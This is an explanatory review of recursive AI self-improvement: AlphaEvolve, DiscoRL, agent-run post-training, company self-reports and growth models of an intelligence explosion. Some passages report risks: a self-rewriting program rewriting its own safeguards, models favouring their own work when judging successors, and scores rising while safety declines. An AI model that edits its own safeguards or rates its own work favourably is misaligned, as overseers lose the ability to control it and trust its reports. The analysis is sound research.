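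Retesting exposes false improvements but doesn't make small real ones easier to find. Suppose one version is 2 points better than another. For that gap to equal two standard errors, a common standard of evidence, each version would have to attempt about 5,000 tasks. The SWE-bench tests cost the team about $6 a task, so this comparison would cost nearly $60,000. Giving both versions the same tasks would probably reduce the number needed.

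Testing a new training method takes more computation, because each test requires training a network. Using small networks reduces the computation, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the results can mislead. Many small improvements contributed to past progress in training, and these are also the hardest to distinguish from luck.

### The evaluation problem

A larger sample doesn't help if nobody can mark the answers. The evaluation problem is the difficulty of telling which of two systems is better when their work is too advanced for the people and tests that would normally judge it. A benchmark stops being useful once a system solves every task in it, since the next system can't score any higher. People can write harder tasks, but these help only while people can still recognise good answers.

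The problem is less severe for some kinds of work, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A beginner can see who won a chess game between two programs that no human could beat. Genewein and colleagues mention a case in which AI generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Some of the work of designing a successor is also easy to check. For example, anyone can measure whether a new training method reaches the same score with half the compute. It is harder to tell whether the score still reflects what people care about, such as good judgement in research.

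One proposal is to let versions of a system compete, as Samuel did with his checkers program, so that the test never becomes too easy. But this requires a contest with clear rules, and AI research has no comparable rule for deciding which version has won.

Another approach is to change the test as the system improves. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve alongside the agents. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its evaluators alongside the agents and divides the process into stages to keep the scores stable. Somebody still has to judge whether each new evaluator is better than the last.

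A third approach is to judge an agent by its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive a whole branch of the family tree is, rather than by one agent's score. This makes sense because some weak agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine had strong descendants. The system still needs a test to score the descendants.

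A system could also judge its own work, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite a 2024 study in which language models that received no outside feedback often failed to correct their own reasoning, and sometimes made it worse. In another study from that year, the better a model was at recognising its own writing, the more it favoured that writing over writing by others. Newer models may do better, but such a bias would be a serious flaw in a machine judging whether its successor is an improvement.

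Any score also leaves things out. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark doesn't measure safety, a self-improving system could become less safe with each generation while its score keeps rising.

### The introspection threshold

In July 2026, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang proposed that recursive self-improvement has a threshold like the one von Neumann described for machines that build machines. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself without outside help only if it can simulate its own workings, which lets it find its faults and predict the effects of a change. They call this computational ability introspection, and do not mean consciousness by it.

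Their argument starts with a program that can print its own code. It does this much as von Neumann's machine copied itself, by using one description twice. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can also run other procedures on its own code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang choose this one:

1. Simulate the code for a limited number of steps.
2. Score the simulated run.
3. Use the score to write a changed version of the code.

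The new version then does the same to itself. The limit in step 1 avoids the difficulty that Rice's theorem raises, because the program checks only what happens during the simulation, so it will miss any fault that appears only afterward.

A program of this kind can provably reach any other program through a series of changes. This result is weaker than it sounds, because one supporting proof has the program step through possible versions of itself in order, using a scoring rule that accepts them all. Such a program would eventually reach an excellent successor but could not recognise it. As Ashby calculated, trying every combination can also take far longer than the age of the universe.

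They also prove that a self-contained program needs a full description of itself to deliberately change any part of its code. They acknowledge that this description doesn't guarantee better performance, which depends partly on the scoring rule. Step 2 therefore assumes that the evaluation problem is already solved.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find no evidence that current language models have crossed the threshold. They ran no new experiments, and the studies they review disagree. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict the first model's behaviour. Another compared 21 models and found no sign that a model has this kind of special knowledge of itself. There is also no established evidence that models in use can read and control their own weights, which take up far more space than the text a model can process at once.

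A machine probably doesn't need this ability to design a successor. DeepMind's engineers had no description of their own brains when they built AlphaZero. A machine that trains a separate network likewise has to understand the training program and test the result, but it doesn't have to understand its own weights. The conjecture is about systems that modify themselves without outside help, but the Darwin Gödel Machine made its gains with an outside benchmark and a model that never changed.

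The proofs also give a practical reason to keep the test outside the program. A program that can rewrite all of its own code can also rewrite any safeguard in that code, so Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that people have to enforce the safeguards from outside, as Lenat had to with EURISKO.

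## What AI systems have contributed to building AI so far

AI systems have already helped build other AI systems, mostly by working on problems whose solutions can be scored. They have sped up the software that trains networks, adjusted training recipes and, in a few trials, attempted whole research projects. What we can learn from each case about AI's ability to design AI depends on who chose the goal, and on whether the system reasoned about which changes to make or tried many and kept what worked.

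### AlphaEvolve and the software behind training

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that has improved some of the software used to train its own underlying language models. A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of a problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores any attempt. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It takes some of the better programs so far from a database and puts them in a prompt.
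2. Language models from Google's Gemini family propose changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The system adds the new programs and their scores to the database.

One problem was how to speed up matrix multiplication, the operation on large grids of numbers that makes up much of the work in training. A chip can't hold a whole grid in its fastest memory, so the software cuts the grid into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the grid's shape and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing tile sizes, and the rule made one important multiplication routine 23 per cent faster on average. The team checked the rule on shapes that the search had not used. The search took days instead of the weeks or months engineers would have needed. Because AlphaEvolve changed only the tiles and not the arithmetic, a bad proposal could slow the routine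 but couldn't make its answers wrong.

The faster routine cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. That saving and the size of the speedup imply that the routine had taken up only about 5 per cent of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about that much.

Another problem was how to share out jobs among the machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory while it still has idle processors wastes those processors. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processors that a job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve found this score:

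−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

The job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 free processors and 16 free gigabytes, it would take half of each, so *c* = *m* = 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 free processors and 80 free gigabytes, *c* is still 0.5 but *m* is 0.1, and the score is −5.8. The job goes to the first machine, where the remaining processors and memory stay in balance. The second machine would have been left with 72 free gigabytes and only 2 free processors to use them. Google says the formula recovers about 0.7 per cent of its computing capacity worldwide.

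AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, though the engineers' usual software caught the same waste later. A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of these chips. It had found policies for managing a cache, a small store of fast memory, in two days instead of months.

These gains came from trial and error, but the trials were well chosen. Selecting the best programs to build on helped, and so did the language models' knowledge. The developers tested the system with parts removed on two mathematical problems. It did worse when the language models always saw the same starting program instead of the best ones so far, and when the prompt left out background information. It also did worse with only a small language model, though the developers tested this on just one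 of the problems.

In the second problem, AlphaEvolve had to improve a short training program that searches for quicker ways to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and a method from 1969 takes 49. After AlphaEvolve had made 15 changes to the code, the program found a method for complex numbers that takes 48. The changes included random noise to help the search explore, and a penalty that pushed its numbers towards whole and half values. According to a comment in the new code, smaller starting values should encourage simpler solutions. That may not be why AlphaEvolve made the change, but an engineer might well have made it for that reason. AlphaEvolve was designing a training process, which then produced a multiplication method that nobody had written down.

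People supplied the goals, which could be hard work. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that best guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. In 2025 AlphaEvolve's developers called the gains to its own models moderate, and said such gains took months to feed into the next version.

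### A learning rule found by a machine

Clune had proposed that an outer loop of training could find learning rules. A Google DeepMind team did this on a large scale with DiscoRL, which it described in *Nature* in 2025. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the rule that turns an agent's rewards into changes in its weights. In DiscoRL, a separate network supplies the rule. As many agents learn to play many games, the outer loop adjusts that network so that they earn more reward. The resulting rule beat the best human-written ones on a standard set of Atari games and also did well on games not used in the search.

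This is the clearest example of a machine producing a better training method than people had, at least for games. It is a weak example of reasoned design, because the outer loop calculated which way to adjust each number without using any hypothesis about learning. People also chose the games, the reward and the architecture of the network that held the rule.

### A-Evolve-Training

Developers usually train a language model on a large body of text, then adjust it to follow instructions or reason better, a stage called post-training. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had a group of AI agents post-train a 30-billion-parameter model for a public logic-puzzle competition run by the chip maker NVIDIA.

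People at Amazon prepared a workspace with the original model, the data, the training code and the tests. Each round then went as follows:

1. Eight identical coding agents start from fresh copies of the workspace. One keeps the original recipe, to show how much scores vary by chance. The other seven each try a different kind of change, such as a new mix of data, and run and debug the training themselves.
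2. Another agent summarises the results and looks up the competition's public leaderboard.
3. A managing agent rewrites the instructions for the next round, under a set of fixed rules that it can't edit.

| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, so the agents closed six-sevenths of the gap between the starting recipe and that entry. Their model ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026.

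In round 3 the agents raised the internal score sharply, mainly by training the model harder on equation puzzles, where it looked weakest, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. When they gave equations less weight, the internal score for equations fell but the leaderboard score did not drop much. The managing agent concluded that the internal test had become misleading. It told the agents in the next round to look for changes that might lower the internal score and raise the leaderboard score, and the leaderboard score rose again.

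Shi and colleagues regard this as discovery and not just optimisation. It fits the definition of a meta-level update in *Who Improves the Robot?*, since the system changed the goal of its own search and kept the change for the next round. But people had already specified, in fixed rules, that the leaderboard was authoritative and that the gap between the two scores was a useful signal. The managing agent still had to notice when the gap mattered and work out what to do about it, which is more than picking the highest score.

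The system checked the leaderboard after every round, so part of the final score may be luck from choosing among many variants. The last round gained only 0.01, and Shi and colleagues ran the campaign once. They have since used the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but there are no human entries at those sizes for comparison.

People also redesigned the system when it failed. In an early version, specialised agents for data, training and testing passed half-finished work to one another, as a human team might. Errors and chance variation built up until nobody could tell which changes had helped. The Amazon team replaced the specialists with identical agents that remember nothing between rounds. Every round also started from the original workspace, so no improved model went on to improve the next one.

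### Making training code faster

Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

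The task suits guided trial and error because the model can rewrite the code, time it and try again repeatedly. The earlier model could do this too, so trial and error alone doesn't explain the improvement over the year. The later model presumably chose better changes to try, unless it also made many more attempts.

The factor of 52 probably wouldn't carry over to a company's main training code, which engineers have already spent years making fast. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent is a more realistic guide to how much improvement remains there. The task also tests only speed. Faster code trains the same small model sooner, but someone still has to find a use for the time saved.

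### A research problem with a score

Anthropic also asked a group of Claude agents to investigate whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will be in the weak model's position. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another.

They were scored on how much of the gap between a weak and a strong model they recovered. Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong model gets 80 per cent when trained on correct answers. If a method gets the strong model to 70 per cent by training it on the weak model's answers, it has recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week, which in this example would mean getting 64.6 per cent of questions right. The agents recovered 97 per cent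 of the gap, which would mean getting 79.4 per cent right. They worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computation.

The agents had about ten times as many working hours as the two people, if the people worked normal weeks. That would matter more in a contest than it does for a company that can run many agents at once. A more serious limitation is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, so the agents may have found methods that suited the particular test. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment, so this looks more like research than any other case with a fixed score.

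### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research questions whose answers couldn't be graded automatically. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

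One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data. Such a model may fail if new data differ from the data it was built for, as when a hospital starts treating a different group of patients. The task was to design a detector that warns of this. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and separate credit for running experiments.

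The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People had to fix one bug in the scaffold and later asked for a clearer rewrite, but they didn't have to help with the experiments. Nine of the team's 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The graders rejected both papers:

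| | Personas | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

The agents' first ideas were good, and graders said they had started with similar approaches themselves. The agents did worse once those ideas ran into difficulty. The detector agent considered six approaches and dismissed them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments with artificial data. With 110 hours left, it could have designed a stronger test or started again, but it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five.

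Both agents also had AI reviewers, one of which never recommended acceptance in any round of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the human graders did later. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but they didn't question the basic approach. Both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

This matters for the evaluation problem because an AI reviewer that can recognise good research could provide a signal for training better researchers. Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility but can't confirm it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

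A repeat of the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold had much the same result. The agent did find real data to test its ideas on, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left little of it for the most promising candidate.

In another part of the study, Kirgis and colleagues asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold after disappointing pilot runs. The model gave too much weight to a single example and changed rules throughout the scaffold without fixing the main problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine had improved its scaffolds considerably, but it had a benchmark that showed which changes helped.

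Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper and weren't allowed to give up, which may have encouraged the negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model on the research itself, because Anthropic limits what the model will do in frontier AI research, and they plan to repeat the work with newer models. But the papers were clear rejections, and a slightly friendlier grader would probably have rejected them too.

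The agents' weakness in judgement may be shrinking. Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether each answer was better than what the researcher did. The best model from November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and the best from April 2026 won 64 per cent. Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The comparison between models is more informative, provided that the judge doesn't favour newer versions of itself. Choosing a better next step is also a smaller decision than abandoning a week's work, which is what the agents in the shadow evaluations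 needed to do.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

The experiments above are small compared with the work inside AI companies, and most information about that work comes from the companies. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not how useful they are.

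A routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the goal of fixing the problem, some text about it and access to the machines. Claude worked out the method itself, trying one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The same work would normally have taken two or three days.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent thought Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, criticized the size and wording of an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR also pointed out that its own research had found people poor at answering such questions accurately, an objection that applies to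 the March poll as well.

Even an accurate figure for coding would be a poor measure of the pace of AI progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by that part's share of the total time. Suppose a project takes ten months, four of them spent writing code. If the coding becomes eight times faster, it takes half a month and the whole project takes six and a half, which is only about 1.5 times faster than before.

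In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The figure was under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August, with people supervising. Leading work is much closer to designing a successor than writing its code is, so this would be the company's most important figure if it is sound. But Anthropic used its own models as raters, and models can favour their own work. In its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Both findings could be true, since an AI system could lead a quarter of the work without speeding up the slowest parts.

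In 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached that goal, and defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. This figure doesn't measure what the agents achieved.

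Over the previous six months, people still had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that only a minimal fraction was high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since records began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that they also had far more computing power. It says people still choose the research priorities, judge the results and decide which systems to scale up.

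Some claims that AI has helped build AI are hard to follow up. Kirgis and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol's help with the post-training of a smaller model, saying it had saved researchers several weeks. The 81-page safety report on the model doesn't mention this help.

### What outsiders can establish

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) say that the existing data come mainly from benchmarks, which may not reflect how companies use AI in practice. They propose measures that companies could track, partly to see whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety.

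Better evidence would not always reduce the contribution that companies claim for AI. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, partly because its argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

The research organisation RAND published a review of the evidence, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), in October 2026. The review found that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. It also found no systematic reporting of how much computing power companies give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI proposed. The second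 gap matters most for the question of design, because the published figures might look much the same whether AI wrote all of a company's code and people supplied every important idea, or the reverse.

### How much the missing part matters

Anthropic agrees that people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends, but argues that this may not slow progress much. It says that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude is already good at.

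Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, produced most of the gain from better methods that they could explain. If that pattern continues, an AI system that can make only incremental improvements would miss most of such gains, though it might still help a company use more computing power.

Even so, some large gains don't need rare insight. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind worked out the better balance between model size and amount of training text by training more than 400 models with different combinations of the two. Agents that can run hundreds of experiments might manage that today if somebody gave them the question and enough computing power. The transformer is a harder case, because somebody had to think of doing without the LSTM's running memory before any experiment could show that it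 would help.

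## Whether improvements compound, and what forecasters expect

An intelligence explosion requires more than one better successor. Each system must design a better one in turn, and the gains must not shrink too quickly or take too long. Yampolskiy's program for speeding up code would produce a better successor, but its second gain was much smaller than its first, so the improvements would soon stop.

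### The growth equation

Researchers often model such a series with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*.

Here *A* measures how capable or efficient the AI is, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast *A* is rising. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* describes how much a better AI speeds up further improvement. Doubling *A* doubles the speed if *r* is 1 and quadruples it if *r* is 2.

| Value of *r* | How *A* grows |
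|---|---|
| Below 0 | More and more slowly |
| 0 | By the same amount each year |
| Between 0 and 1 | By a larger amount each year, but a smaller percentage |
| 1 | Exponentially, by the same percentage each year |
| Above 1 | By a larger percentage each year, reaching infinity on a fixed date |

In the last case, the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date by which *A* passes every finite level. Few researchers, if any, expect this to happen literally. Those who use the equation treat it as a biologist might treat exponential growth in a rabbit population, knowing that it will stop fitting when the food runs out.

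### Where the exponent comes from

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how to get *r* from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*).

- *A* is now the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour a given amount of compute can supply.
- *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is how productive each researcher is.
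- *λ* (lambda) is at most 1 and reflects researchers getting in each other's way. If *λ* is 0.75, twice as many researchers get only 2^0.75, or about 1.68, times as much done.
- *β* (beta) is above 0 and reflects ideas becoming harder to find. Each time *A* doubles, the percentage growth that a given research effort produces falls by a factor of 2^*β*.

With a fixed number of human researchers, *r* is 1 − *β*, so growth is slower than exponential. But suppose AI systems do all the research, using an amount of compute *C*. The research labour is then *C* × *A*, because more efficient software gets more work out of the same chips. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives

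d*A*/d*t* = *δ*(*CA*)^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*) = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

If the compute stays fixed, everything before the last *A* is a constant, and *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is therefore faster than exponential if *λ* is larger than *β*.

Suppose *λ* is 0.75 and *β* is 0.5. When efficiency doubles, the larger workforce does 1.68 times as much research, but harder ideas reduce the growth from a given effort by a factor of 1.41. Overall, the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.19. If *β* is 1 instead, harder ideas halve the return on effort, and the growth rate falls to 0.84 of what it was. If the first doubling takes a year in each case, the later ones take:

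| | *β* = 0.5, so *r* = 1.25 | *β* = 0.75, so *r* = 1 | *β* = 1, so *r* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 0.84 years | 1 year | 1.19 years |
| Fifth doubling | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| Tenth doubling | 0.21 years | 1 year | 4.8 years |
| First ten together | 5.2 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

In the first column, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 6.3 years. These values of *λ* and *β* are illustrative, but they show that a fairly small difference in how quickly ideas get harder to find can change the result greatly.

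This version of the model is about efficiency, so its AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. The model doesn't cover how well they would do that, which was the subject of Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

### Generation time

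The growth equation also lets each gain speed up research immediately. In practice, a successor can't help until someone has designed, trained and installed it. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that whether growth can reach a vertical asymptote depends more on it than on the size of each gain.

Suppose *A* starts at 1, with *k* = 1 and *r* = 2. If improvement is continuous, *A* reaches infinity after one year. If the gains arrive only at the end of each year, *A* is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but *A* is finite on every date because a finite number of rounds have each added a finite amount.

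To reach infinity, the rounds have to keep getting shorter. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes half a year, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

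so computers would become infinitely fast after four years.

Suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because making new chips takes that long. After four years, computers are only 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed rises 16-fold every year, which is extremely fast but only exponential.

The rounds also have to shrink quickly enough for infinitely many of them to finish by some date. If they last 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, a thousand rounds take about 7.5 years, a million take about 14, and the total grows without limit. If the rounds do shrink quickly enough, *A* has a vertical asymptote even when each round adds the same small amount to it.

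Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new way to print chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. A program can rewrite a scaffold in seconds, but Ord expects a fixed model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, to run out of improvements.

Ord considers it plausible that progress would speed up as machines took over the work and shortened each round of improvement, then settle into a faster exponential and eventually level off. This could still be dangerous, because if AI made research even ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

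### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad argues that improvements are unlikely to compound for long, partly because ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

This reply works well against Good, who thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It works less well against Ord's version, where *β* already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find and growth can still speed up. The history of chips comes from a period when better chips didn't add researchers. Acceleration depends on whether the AI workforce would grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

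Past progress gives a rough estimate of *λ*/*β*. While efficiency grows at a steady rate, the ratio equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, takes both efficiency and research effort to have roughly tripled each year. That makes the ratio about 1, the border between speeding up and slowing down. A small error in either growth rate could put the ratio on either side of 1, so the history doesn't settle the dispute.

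Thorstad also argues that a process with many necessary steps can go only as fast as the slowest allows. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could end a period of rapid progress. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed. In what the economists call a "growth spurt", AI systems might make quick gains on such problems, then stall because they can't improve the rest of the training process.

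*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. Several prominent researchers have observed that agents contribute to AI research mainly by picking low-hanging fruit. If the robot never gets taller, its contribution soon ends. If each successor can reach higher, how much the robots contribute depends largely on how many apples are left at each height.

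Thorstad's remaining objection is that extra computation brings weak returns. Computers have become exponentially faster, while performance at tasks such as chess has improved only about linearly. Ord points out that the rate of improvement depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program whose rating rises linearly, by 100 points a year, therefore improves its odds exponentially.

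This weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it equally weakens claims that AI is improving exponentially. Neither scale measures how much better a program has become at AI research. The choice of scale matters less for claims of a vertical asymptote, because if a quantity reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm.

### Whether research needs scarce compute

The bottleneck researchers argue about most is compute for experiments. A company with an AI that can do research could run a million copies of it, but the copies would need chips to test their ideas. They will help a great deal if good ideas can largely replace experiments, but most of the copies will be waiting for chips if every idea needs a large training run.

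Economists often describe such a trade-off with the formula

research output = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*E*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

where *L* is labour and *E* is compute for experiments, both measured against today's level. The number *ρ* (rho) is higher when one can more easily replace the other. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 while the compute for experiments stays the same:

| How easily labour replaces experiments | *ρ* | Research output |
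|---|---|---|
| Easily | ½ | 30 times as high |
| Moderately | close to 0 | 10 times as high |
| With difficulty | −1 | 2 times as high |

In the last case, even an infinite number of researchers could only double the output.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 10 per cent of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. This shows that experiments are valuable at today's prices, but it doesn't show whether better researchers would need fewer of them. In earlier work, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the nine economists, used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to try to measure how well each can replace the other. Their results were inconclusive, partly because it isn't clear whether experiments have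 to grow along with the largest models.

Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests that they may have to, because the transformer's advantage was much smaller in small networks. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic quality. If compute is stuck at 10, better algorithms raise capability until their quality also reaches 10, after which capability stays at 100.

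A company whose AI earns more money can buy more chips, which would loosen the limit. But chips need buildings and electricity, which take time to provide. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could settle much of this by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

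### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI progress has reached what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems alone are enough to make progress speed up. Human labour, compute and other outside inputs could then stay the same. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and reasoned as follows:

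1. Multiplying training efficiency by about 2.7 raises a model's score by roughly 6.5 points, so one more point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency.
2. Efficiency and research effort have recently grown at about the same rate, so 15 per cent more efficiency takes about 15 per cent more research effort.
3. The process therefore sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.
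4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold benefit. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point.

Nine is less than 15, so they conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger. The feedback would have reached the threshold only if the 16 points had made researchers at least nine times as productive.

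The fourfold figure is probably too high, which supports their conclusion. But the threshold is uncertain too. They list several estimates of how fast training efficiency improves, and putting each into their formula gives a different result:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Threshold per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18 per cent |
| 3 times | 15 per cent |
| 10 times | 7 per cent |

The highest estimate covers the whole training process and would put the threshold below the measured 9 per cent. However, if AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, the benefit is about 4 per cent a point, which is below the threshold in every row. The benefit from the latest models could also be much larger than the average over 16 points.

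In a METR research note (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result is therefore better evidence that AI progress wasn't sustaining itself over this period as a whole than evidence that it won't start to soon.

Self-sustaining acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems might keep getting better at making training efficient, which is easy to score, while improving much less at work that is hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. Each successor would then be better at optimising software, but not necessarily better at choosing research problems.

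### Recursive criticality and recursive gain

Fast progress doesn't prove that improvements are compounding, because a company can also speed up by spending more. Two recent proposals are meant to distinguish these causes.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, borrows an idea from the study of epidemics. A disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Similarly, improvements in AI amplify one another if this number is above 1:

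*R* = *χa*/*σ*.

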